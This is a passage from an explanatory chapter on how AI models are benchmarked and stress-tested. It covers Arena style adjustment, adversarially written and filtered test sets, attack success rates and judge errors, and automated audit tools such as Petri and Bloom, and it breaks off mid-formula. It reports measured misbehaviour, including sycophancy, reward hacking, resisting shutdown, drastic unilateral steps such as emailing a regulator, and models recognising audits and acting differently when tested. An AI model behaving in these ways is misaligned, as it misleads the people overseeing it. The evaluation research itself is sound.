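Answer length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each of the others. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of votes between equally strong models.

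The adjustment moved some models a long way. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily right, though. LMSYS acknowledges that longer answers may also be better, for instance when they include the reasoning behind a solution. The adjustment can then take away credit that the model deserved. Separating the effect of style from that of quality would require an experiment that varied an answer's style and kept its content the same.

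Arena has since made it normal to adjust its text rankings for style, with exceptions. In August 2025 it left the adjustment out of the ranking for models with web search, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 it added two more corrections, after it had started turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. In those chats, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to.

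None of this helps when a well-written answer is wrong and the voter doesn't notice. In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with automated checks of factual claims. The default ranking still measures preference, and it can differ widely from rankings based on tests with answer keys. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 tied for second on LiveBench in November but entered Arena's overall ranking in seventh place.

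### Freezing a set of real prompts

A tester can also collect good prompts from users once and give the same ones to every model. Arena-Hard does this with 500 demanding English prompts from Arena, and a language model judges the answers instead of Arena's visitors. WildBench, from 2024, similarly uses 1,024 tasks from logs of real conversations with chatbots. Developers can run these tests without waiting for thousands of votes.

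Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between Arena-Hard and Arena's own ranking. A high correlation is easier to reach when the models range from weak to strong, and it doesn't guarantee that closely matched models are in the right order. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, or about 16 points on Arena's scale, the same as the gap between first and fourth place in November 2026.

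Freezing the prompts also brings back contamination and saturation, and the prompts stop reflecting what people currently ask. Language models replace the human voters, and in September 2026, Arena reported that models acting as judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

Arena's *Product Changelog* dates its newest method, AutoEval, to July 2026. AutoEval takes recent prompts from the live site, each with another model's answer, and has a new model answer the same prompts. A "reward model", which Arena trained on millions of past votes to predict which answer people will prefer, then chooses between the two answers. The prompts stay recent and the result arrives within an hour, but because the reward model is trained on past votes, it may miss changes in what people prefer.

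Arena tested AutoEval on models released after the reward model's training data ended, and found that its rankings had a correlation above 0.98 with the live rankings. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were over 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was over 15 points. It could therefore have distinguished Gemini 4 Carbon from the model in fourth place, but neither it nor the live votes could reliably order the models from seventh to tenth.

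## Questions written to make a chosen model fail

Many of the prompts that Arena's visitors write are too easy to separate good models. A tester who wants harder prompts can pay people to write questions that a current model gets wrong. These questions will be hard for that model, but using them to compare it with other models may be unfair.

### Writing against a model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this method for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a second statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A paid writer received a passage and one of these three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misjudge. The writer saw the model's answer at once and, if it was right, tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones.

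One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer stated that the crowd thought they knew the goose's name. This statement follows from the passage, but the model chose "neither".

Two other people then labelled each statement that had fooled the model, and a third broke ties. The test sets contain only statements that passed this check. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model, partly on the new material, and started again with new passages. The first target was BERT, and the next two were versions of RoBERTa, a stronger language model.

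Confirmed errors made up 18.3% of the statements in the first round and 8.1% in the second. In the third round, the rate rose slightly to 8.6% even though the model was stronger, because the passages came from more varied sources. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell to 6.9%. This kind of error rate therefore depends on the passages as well as the model.

Dynabench is a public website where people write questions to make a chosen model fail. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports confirmed error rates of 33% to 44% on the site's first four tasks: inference, reading comprehension, sentiment and hate speech. The inputs behind these rates differ from model to model, because writers react to the model in front of them, as do attackers who test each model with its own attacks. But once a round is over, every model can answer the collected questions, which then form a shared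 fresh set, though one written to make a single model or a few fail.

Kiela and colleagues chose this approach because they consider a model's worst case more important than its average case. It measures accuracy on statements that people found while looking for a weakness, while an ordinary test measures accuracy on typical statements. The two scores can therefore differ widely and both be correct. Models that scored over 90% on ordinary inference tests could not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI.

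### How the target model ranks

The table compares the two RoBERTa targets with BERT models that had also trained on the earlier rounds. MNLI is an ordinary inference test.

| Round | RoBERTa (target) on this round | BERT on this round | RoBERTa on MNLI | BERT on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.3% | 32.6% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 33.4% | 91.0% | 86.3% |

RoBERTa beats BERT by almost 5 points on MNLI but scores 13 points lower than BERT on the questions written to make RoBERTa fail. BERT hasn't solved these questions, since random guessing among three labels would give 33%. RoBERTa scores below 33% because the test excludes every statement it judged correctly while the questions were being written. BERT scored zero in the first round, when it was the only target, for the same reason.

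RoBERTa's scores are above zero because the writers wrote against several copies of it, trained from different random starting points, and each statement had to fool only one copy. Since the scores are still far below 33%, the writers must have found weaknesses that the copies shared.

Training on the new material removes most of the disadvantage. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the combined test, BERT scored 49.3%, and a third model, XLNet, scored 55.1%. The combined test has 3,200 questions, so XLNet's lead over RoBERTa is only about one standard error.

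### Filtering out easy questions

Writing a new set of questions against each of many models would take a lot of work. Adversarial filtering takes less, because it starts with an existing test and deletes the questions that are easy for a chosen model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) could therefore repeat it with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*.

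Phang and colleagues adapted a method called AFLite. It first trains the chosen model on a small part of the training data and uses it to turn each question into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a random part of the data. If enough classifiers answer a test question correctly, AFLite deletes the question, and the process repeats until few easy questions are left. Phang and colleagues filtered four tests this way, using each of 18 models in turn, and then gave the remaining questions to fully trained versions of all 18.

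Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%. The models' ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. This dependence was strongest on the two inference tests with strong filters. On two tests of commonsense reasoning, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied.

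Phang and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for this. Filtering may produce tests that are unreliable for comparing models, or the remaining questions may be so hard that models often guess, which leaves more of the ranking to chance. On MNLI, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% after strong filtering, so models next to each other in the ranking were on average about 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 questions remained, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and many of these neighbours could swap places by chance.

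Chance explains another of their results less well. When a model took a test that had been filtered using that same model, it usually fell several places in the ranking, and no model rose. Chance tends to push the best models down, because they have little room to rise, but it should move models in the middle up about as often as down. The consistent fall is better evidence that filtering hurts the filter model more than other models.

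The filters also selected questions on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each question in the two inference tests, and at least three had to agree on the answer. Stronger filter models left questions with lower agreement. These questions could be hard ones on which people make careless mistakes, or they could be ambiguous or wrongly labelled. If many labels are doubtful, a model can lose points for a reasonable answer.

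Phang and colleagues found similar but weaker evidence in Adversarial NLI. In the second and third rounds, most models scored near chance and RoBERTa scored well below chance. The largest DeBERTa models did better, so a test set aimed at one model can still identify a much stronger one.

### What repeated rounds can achieve

Nie and colleagues hoped that the loop could continue indefinitely, with better models and harder questions in every round. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) examine mathematically whether the models would keep improving. They assume that developers can always train a model with an error rate of at most e on the current data. Writers then find all of that model's errors, and the next round's data is an equal mixture of the original data and the errors of each earlier model. After three rounds, the three models vote on every answer.

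The vote is wrong only if at least two models are wrong. Let E₀, E₁ and E₂ be the sets of questions that the three models get wrong, and suppose that the original data represents the task well. The first model fails on at most a share e of the questions. Half of the second model's data consists of E₀, so it can fail on at most 2e of that half without exceeding its overall limit. The two models therefore both fail on at most e × 2e = 2e² of all questions. The third model's data has three equal parts, so it can fail on at most 3e of each. This gives 3e² for its errors shared with the first model and 2e × 3e = 6e² for those shared with the second. In total,

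error of the vote ≤ 2e² + 3e² + 6e² = 11e².

The bound on the new error rate is 11e², so e² alone gives only the order of magnitude. If e = 0.1, the bound is 0.11, which guarantees no improvement. For a better model with e = 0.01, the bound is 0.0011, about a ninth of the original error rate.

More rounds of the same kind may not improve on this order. Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which all the models share a blind spot of size e²/8, so a vote among them cannot correct it. Each model still stays within its error limit, because the blind spot is only a small part of the errors it trains on. This is a worst case, but in simulations with small models on an image test and an inference test, the error also levelled off above zero, although a perfect score was possible.

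A two-level design can reduce the error further. It runs the three-round process three times, adding the errors of each run's vote to the data for the next run, and then takes a final vote among the three results. The error is then of order e³, or 0.001 for e = 0.1. However, the constant in the proof is 543, so this bound also guarantees nothing at e = 0.1. At e = 0.01 the bound is about 0.0005, half the bound for three rounds, but the design requires nine rounds.

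Wrong labels make matters worse. Suppose there are two possible labels, 5% of the questions have random ones, and models fail on at most another 1% of all questions. Any model will fail on about half of the randomly labelled questions, or 2.5% of the total. At least 0.025 / 0.035 ≈ 71% of the errors that writers find will then come from random labels. All the errors they find make up half of the next round's data, so the share of randomly labelled questions rises from 5% to at least 38%.

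The result on voting is about the quality of the trained models, so it has little bearing on whether a test ranks models correctly. The result on label noise matters for testing too, and it fits the low agreement that Phang and colleagues found. Human checks can limit label noise. In samples of 500 questions from each round of Adversarial NLI, an expert considered only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable.

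### Better training data is not a fairer test

The strongest evidence for continuing past a few rounds comes from *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021). The researchers ran 20 rounds of an inference task on just ten passages, with three groups of people writing statements. One group saw no model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model the researchers retrained after every round.

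Over the first four rounds, the models trained on ordinary statements did best. By the end, the model trained on statements written against the changing target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. The statements written against the changing target also helped another model, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% with them and 83.1% with ordinary ones. On two inference tests with other passages, however, all three kinds of data led to similar accuracy.

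This is consistent with Shirali and colleagues' proof, which shows only that more rounds may fail to help. It does not settle whether adversarial statements make a good test, because Wallace and colleagues used them only as training data and measured accuracy on about 1,000 statements that researchers had written without a model in the loop. Training data that concentrates on one model's weaknesses can still be useful, but a test with the same bias can rank the models in the wrong order.

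### The same bias in current tests

Recent tests often select questions that models get wrong, because developers' best models answer most ordinary questions correctly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of difficult academic questions, let contributors submit an exact-answer question only if every model in a panel that included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 got it wrong. Contributors could submit a multiple-choice question even if one model answered it correctly, since that model might have guessed. The panel models still score slightly above zero on the finished test, partly because their answers vary from one attempt to the next.

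A rule this strict makes it unfair to compare panel models with models outside the panel. Suppose two equally good models each solve 10% of the candidate questions, including 5% that both solve. Removing the questions the first model solves leaves 90% of the candidates. The first model scores 0% on them, and the second scores 5/90, or about 5.6%.

Other tests use milder rules. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, rejects a question if the models in its difficulty check meet more than 60% of the scoring criteria on average over five attempts. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 tasks that leading models mostly did well on, then kept the groups of tasks with the lowest average scores from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Selecting whole groups should reduce the bias, because one model's failure on one task has little effect on which tasks are kept.

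*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, includes a check for bias against the models used to select its questions. Its developers kept the 1,696 of 2,665 questions that at least one of seven models had failed. They repeated the selection with six models and tested the seventh, and report almost no bias for models of middling ability. They also tested Qwen3.8-27B, which was not one of the seven. Its score fell from 72.0% on the full set to 59.0% on the selected questions, while the average for the seven fell from 73.2% to 57.9%.

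Qwen thus went from 1.2 points below the average to 1.0 above it. Judging by the scores, it failed about 50 of the 969 deleted questions, all of which the seven models had passed. If Qwen had been on the panel, those 50 would have stayed in the test, and its score would have been about 57.3%. Staying off the panel raised its score by about 1.7 points, which is small but could matter when comparing models with similar scores.

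Li (2026) proves in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that a panel model's own vote can never raise its score, as long as the test scores the same answers that determined its vote. Suppose a panel has four models, and a question stays if fewer than two of them pass it. Model A's vote matters only when exactly one of the others passes. The question is then removed if A passes and stays if A fails, so A's vote can only remove questions it got right or keep questions it got wrong.

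Kiela and colleagues suggested using many different models as targets to reduce the dependence on any one of them, and Li's results support this. With randomly chosen panels on BigCodeBench, a programming test, a model's own vote lowered its score by 4.07 points on a panel of 8 but only 0.39 points on a panel of 96. About a third of the loss remained when the model answered the same tasks in another prompt format, so the filter had selected for the model's weaknesses as well as its unlucky attempts. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, other models in that family lost 0.66 points more than they did with a more varied panel.

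MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, shows what this does to a published benchmark. Its makers removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li found results on the original MMLU for five of the eight and compared them with unrelated models of similar accuracy. On the questions that MMLU-Pro kept, the five did 1.68 points worse on average. Llama-2-13B lost 5.36 points, while Yi-6B gained about 1 point. (The MMLU-Pro team also reviewed the questions afterwards, so the filter may not be the only cause.)

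Li's data also supports both of Phang and colleagues' readings. Among the five filter models and 70 unrelated ones, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order on the kept questions, far more than the 16 to 39 expected from random selection. Most of these changes involved models that scored close to guessing. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which random selection could easily produce. But when Li added models that other developers had built from the filter models, 36 pairs changed order by more than chance could explain. In all 36, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2, whose family had held four of the eight votes.

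Current tests therefore do have this bias, but it is usually too small to change the order of models whose scores are far apart and well above chance. It matters most under strict rules with small panels, or when a leaderboard mixes panel models with newer ones. Li recommends that test makers publish the names and votes of the panel models, and that leaderboards list these models separately. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filter models to judge how hard a test is.

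### Wrong answer keys and a shrinking supply

Choosing questions because a model fails them also favors faulty questions, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), reviewers closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports expert audits of several physics benchmarks and concludes that flaws in the questions and scoring make leading models look substantially weaker than they are. In many cases, a model had solved the problem correctly but the official solution was wrong.

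Better checking would remove many of these questions, but it requires people who can tell whether the model or the answer key is right. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that such people are becoming scarce as models approach the limits of human expertise. Research mathematicians reportedly spent months producing the few hundred problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Writers also spend time on questions that the model turns out to answer correctly. Making questions longer or more complicated is easier, but it often adds ambiguity faster than difficulty.

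## Attacks and automated audits that adapt to the model

Once testers finish writing questions to make one model fail, they can give the same fresh set to other models. Many safety tests can't work that way, because the tester wants to see how a model behaves over a whole conversation and responds to each of the model's answers. Two models therefore receive different inputs even if both conversations start with the same words.

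### Why the conversations diverge

Developers have people look for harmful or unwanted behaviour in their models, which is called red teaming. Suppose a tester wants to know whether coding assistants will approve a bad change to a program when a user insists, and asks two models to approve a change that removes a security check. Model A refuses and explains the risk, while model B asks whether another part of the program does the same check. A sensible tester would then dispute the risk with model A but answer model B's question, so the models receive different inputs from the second message on.

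In symbols, let g be the tester's goal, x the tester's messages and y the model's answers. The message at turn t is

xₜ = f(g, x₁, y₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁),

where f stands for the way the tester reacts. Even if g, x₁ and f are the same for both models, different answers lead to different messages. A second conversation with the same model can diverge too, because its answers vary at random.

If the tester replayed A's conversation to B word for word, the second message would dispute something B never said, and B might behave well only because the conversation made no sense. The replay would also favour B, because it would test for weaknesses that the tester had found in A.

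With human testers, f itself changes. A tester who has spent a week on model A comes to model B with more practice, and another tester may be more skilled. Rotating testers between models in random order spreads these differences more evenly, but it doesn't make the inputs the same.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of their goals that a judge counts as achieved. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw about which model is safer or which attack is stronger. They consider a comparison meaningful when the rates estimate quantities worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and measure those quantities accurately ("measurement validity").

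Models can be compared without being given identical inputs. A medical trial also compares groups of different patients, but it has to measure the same outcome in each group, such as three-year survival. For an attack success rate, the tester has to define what counts as a success, which population of goals the test samples, and the conditions of testing, including the number of tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when the number of tries differs. An earlier study had compared two attack methods on the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method with 89%, the researchers collected 392 answers to each harmful request and had the judge score the most promising one. For the other, they collected a single answer. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

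1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. A request that works once in 100 tries therefore counts as a success about 98% of the time under one rule and 1% under the other.

The number of tries per request can change which of two models looks safer. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer on each try, whatever the request, while model B always gives one to 12% of the requests and never to the rest. With one try per request, A looks safer, at 5% against 12%. With 50 tries, A fails on 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% of the requests and B still fails on 12%. Both comparisons are correct, but a tester who worries about persistent attackers should care more about the second.

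Repeating a request unchanged can appear to work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, unaltered, 50 times each. The judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on this model with about as many tries, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

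The goals also have to be requests that a safe model should refuse. Ten of the 160 requests were about political activities, a category in which the earlier study reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Answering harmless requests raises the measured attack success rate but doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

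### Judges that make more mistakes on one model

Let α be a model's true success rate under attack. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts. The expected score is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. Yet one system scores 46% and the other 60%. The judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 76% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Out of 100 attempts on each, it therefore counts 38 real and 8 false successes for the first system, and 45 real and 15 false ones for the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because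 it is the same for both systems.

If people label a sample of answers from each system, the tester can estimate both error rates and solve for the true rate:

α = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for the first system and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for the second. False positives matter most when real successes are rare. With a true rate of 1%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the score is about 6%, and 85% of the counted successes are false positives.

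Judges do make mistakes more often with some models than with others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels and finds that their accuracy varies with the type of attack and the subject, and that smaller models' answers are slightly harder to judge. Few studies of attacks report the judge's errors separately for each model.

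### Petri and Bloom

A language model can take the human tester's place, which makes it practical to repeat an adaptive test hundreds of times with the same tester. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model talks to the model under test, called the target, and a judge model then scores the transcript.

The auditor works from a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to set up. One of the built-in seeds tests whether the target flatters a user in a manic episode. The auditor writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a deployed model receives), plays the user and makes up the results of any software tools the target calls. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and continue differently. According to Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Inspect Petri*, an audit has up to 30 turns by default,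 and the judge can score it from 1 to 10 on each of 38 dimensions.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 seeds. Two auditors each ran every seed once on each target, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored every transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores per target. These scores are far from independent, because each transcript has three scores and each seed has six. Anthropic cautions that the scores are meaningful mainly in relative terms. Their absolute level depends on how many seeds give the target an opportunity to show a behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

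*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, May 2026) reported that Anthropic had transferred the tool to a nonprofit and released Petri 3.0. Anthropic says the transfer should make it credible that Petri's results are independent of any AI developer. Petri 3.0 lets testers change the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish runs the target with the system prompt and surrounding software of a real product.

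Petri looks for many kinds of problem, while *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. A model reads the tester's description of the behaviour and writes scenarios that might bring it out. An auditor acts out each scenario with the target, and a judge scores the result. The main measure is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. Running Bloom again with the same configuration can produce new scenarios as well as new conversations.

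The latest version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, runs on Petri's auditor and target. It writes the scenarios in a separate step, so a tester can test several models on the same set. Meridian Labs advises users to cite the full configuration with their results.

| Test | What a tester can hold constant | What still differs between models |
|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | Goals, opening message, time limit, scoring rules | Later messages, testers' experience |
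| Petri | Seed instructions, auditor, judge, scoring dimensions, turn limit | Invented details, tool results, messages |
| Bloom | Description of the behaviour, scenarios, auditor, judge, turn limit | Tool results, messages |
| Bloom with fixed single questions | Exact prompts, judge | Nothing in the input |

Bloom's option for fixed single questions turns the test into a shared set, at the price of the adaptation.

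Using the same seeds for every model makes the scores somewhat easier to compare, because the tester can subtract one model's score from another's on each seed. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) does this for GPT-4.1 and four fine-tuned versions of it, with 100 seeds for each of 15 kinds of failure. The average scores ranged only from 2.82 to 3.04 on Petri's ten-point scale. The paper warns against treating the 1,500 pairs of scores as independent, because scores for the same kind of failure tend to be similar.

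### How much scores vary between runs, auditors and judges

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, measured the effect of each role with SimpleAudit, a tool that resembles Petri but always uses one fixed list of scenarios. SimpleAudit scores models from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. They used Qwen models of several sizes as auditor, target and judge, and the targets included altered copies that no longer refuse harmful requests. The target had the largest effect on the score (a partial η² of 0.52), but the auditor (0.28) and the judge (0.25) also had large effects. Each figure leaves out the variation due to the other two roles, so the three can add up to more than 1.

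Gautam and colleagues also ran each combination ten times. For unaltered targets, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and an average of nine runs differed from it by 0.9. They conclude that ten runs are stable to within about one point, but the nine runs are part of the ten, so the two averages are bound to be close. A typical difference of 8.3 points for single runs implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for a ten-run average, and about 5 points for the difference between two separate ten-run averages.

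That was with eight scenarios. A later comparison used 36, and the standard deviation between runs was 4 to 5 points for the two models with reported figures. The difference between two ten-run averages would therefore have a standard error of about 2 points.

Gautam and colleagues found that changing the judge mostly shifted all the scores up or down together, which does little harm to comparisons provided the judge makes similar errors on every model. Changing the auditor altered the gaps between models' scores. When they used GPT-5 as the auditor, even the safe models scored so low that the differences between them collapsed. An auditor can therefore be too strong for comparing models, just as a question that every model fails can't distinguish between them.

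*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on auditors. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 audited the same two targets with Petri. In some audits, the auditor could look at a real open-source program for inspiration. Each score in the table is an average over 20 audits, and 10 is the worst score. "Sycophancy" here means supporting a bad code change under pressure, and "reward hacking" means using an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task.

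| Behaviour | Auditor | Real program available | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 5.70 | 3.35 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | No | 7.40 | 2.35 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | Yes | 6.50 | 2.80 |
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | No | 3.85 | 4.78 |

DeepSeek is the more sycophantic model in three of the four comparisons and the less sycophantic in the fourth, by 0.9 points. That reversal could easily be chance, but giving the program to GPT-5.6 as the auditor moved the gap by 3.25 points, or about 3.3 standard errors. GPT-5.6 found almost no reward hacking in either target, while Grok found clearly more in both.

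When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor, GPT-5.6, transcripts of Grok's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark, Grok's reward hacking score rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Across the four pairs of models, most of the increase appeared even when the auditors received only the benchmark's abstract. The transcripts made no difference when the seed instructions were worded differently.

Gupta and colleagues report similar sensitivity in Bloom. They secretly instructed Claude models to behave oddly, for instance by growing more cheerful during a conversation, and tested whether Bloom could tell them from ordinary ones. It could for nine of ten odd behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. But with GPT-5 as the auditor, the difference in cheerfulness between the instructed and ordinary models was only about 1 point, compared with about 6 for other auditors.

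Rankings were not always stable either. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much each favoured itself when judging. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every ranking is the same. W was 0.63 across four conversation lengths but 0.38 across four levels of auditor reasoning. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so 0.38 is not clearly better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still the least biased in nearly every set-up.

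Judges also disagree about the same transcript. The three judges that Slater and colleagues used reached a Krippendorff's α of 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In the SimpleAudit experiments, the smallest judge gave a pass or a minor rating to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 rated severe, while the two larger Qwen judges did so in about 10%.

### Whether models recognise an audit

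An auditor that invents a company, its files and its staff will include errors that would not appear in a real workplace. If the target model detects from these errors that it is being tested, it may behave better than usual, or worse, as if its actions had no consequences. A comparison is then biased if one model detects the test more often than another.

Researchers can measure an audit's realism by scanning transcripts for remarks by the target that it may be in a test, but this misses suspicions that the target doesn't express. They can also show a model an audit and a real conversation and ask which is real. The "realism win rate" is how often the model picks the audit, so 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary Petri audits had win rates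 between 1% (GPT-5.5) and 14% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) when the target model made the comparison.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. The models' AUC (0.5 is guessing) ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer models did better within each commercial family. The models' ranking could change with the source of the real transcripts, because all the judges compared in the study rated Claude's conversations as more natural than those of GPT or Gemini models. A model that can recognise a test when asked may also not think about it unprompted or act on it.

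An audit can seem artificial because of the situation it presents as well as its staging, such as the prompts and tools. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and programs. The win rate of its reward hacking audits rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with the same material until they rewrote the seed instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also mistook some real conversations for tests, especially harmful ones. To separate the effects of situation and staging, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) runs ordinary tasks from real use through the audit software, so that only the staging is artificial.

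Making audits more realistic can change how models compare. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft several versions of each message and keep the most lifelike. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. The lifelike audits were also subtler and more gradual, and they left out the extreme situations in which GPT-5.5 had taken drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, so its lower score doesn't show that it had been reacting to the artificiality of the other audits. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, more often went along with harm hidden in routine work.

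Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in Sonnet 4.5's reward hacking as realism increased. Slater and colleagues reran those scenarios with other models. On a ten-point scale, scores fell in three of four pairs when the auditor had real programs. The drop was not significant with the original yes-or-no scoring, so the earlier study may have missed a modest effect.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that continue recorded real sessions. In its realism check, three targets continue the same ten sessions, so their inputs share a long, real opening before they diverge.

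### Which claims survive separate inputs

A single transcript is enough to show that a failure exists, if someone checks it and the judge's label is right. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their conditions for comparing rates. Finding no failures doesn't show that none exist. If an auditor finds none in 300 independent audits, the true failure rate for such audits could still be about 1%, and another auditor might succeed where this one didn't, as Grok did with reward hacking.

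A rate is also still meaningful if the report states the tester, goals, judge and budget, because all four are part of what it measures. Ahlqvist and colleagues let an auditor use 235 turns over several branches instead of 30 in one conversation, and picked the worst branch for each seed. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for all three targets. A rate measured with one budget is therefore a poor guide to the rate with another, and none of these rates predicts how often the behaviour occurs with real users, who are not all trying to provoke it.

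The claim that one model is safer than another needs the most support. Gautam and colleagues compared Borealis, a Norwegian model, with Google's Gemma 3 at four sizes, using the same 36 scenarios, auditor and judge. Borealis scored 14.2, 7.0 and 6.0 points higher at the three larger sizes, more than chance variation between runs would explain. In the scenarios about language, though, Borealis had more severe failures than Gemma at three of the four sizes. The evidence supports saying that the larger Borealis models are safer on these scenarios and against this auditor, but a public agency that mainly cares about language might still choose Gemma.

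Testers can strengthen such a claim by repeating the comparison with other auditors and judges. In the sycophancy results from Slater and colleagues, DeepSeek scores higher with both auditors when neither has the real program, but the gap ranges from 2.35 to 5.05 points. This is fair evidence that DeepSeek scores higher in this kind of audit, but poor evidence of how much higher. Measuring that difference would require placing the adaptive conversations on a common scale.

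## How much precision is lost when models answer different questions

A tester can compare two models that answered different questions, but for the same precision, each model has to answer about twice as many questions as it would if both answered the same ones. This assumes the two sets are equally hard on average, because adding questions doesn't correct for a difference in difficulty.

### The variance of a difference

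Suppose model A solves 72% of 500 questions and model B solves 68%. Each answer scores 1 or 0, so its variance is p(1 − p), or 0.2016 for A and 0.2176 for B. If the models answered separate random samples from the same population of questions, the errors in their scores are independent and the variances add up:

Var(gap) = (0.2016 + 0.2176) / 500 ≈ 0.00084.

The standard error is the square root, 2.9 points. A's 4-point lead is only 1.4 standard errors, and the 95% range for the true gap runs from −1.7 to 9.7 points.

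If both models answered the same 500 questions, an unusually hard sample lowers both scores, and most of this shared bad luck disappears when the tester subtracts one score from the other. The formula therefore subtracts twice the covariance:

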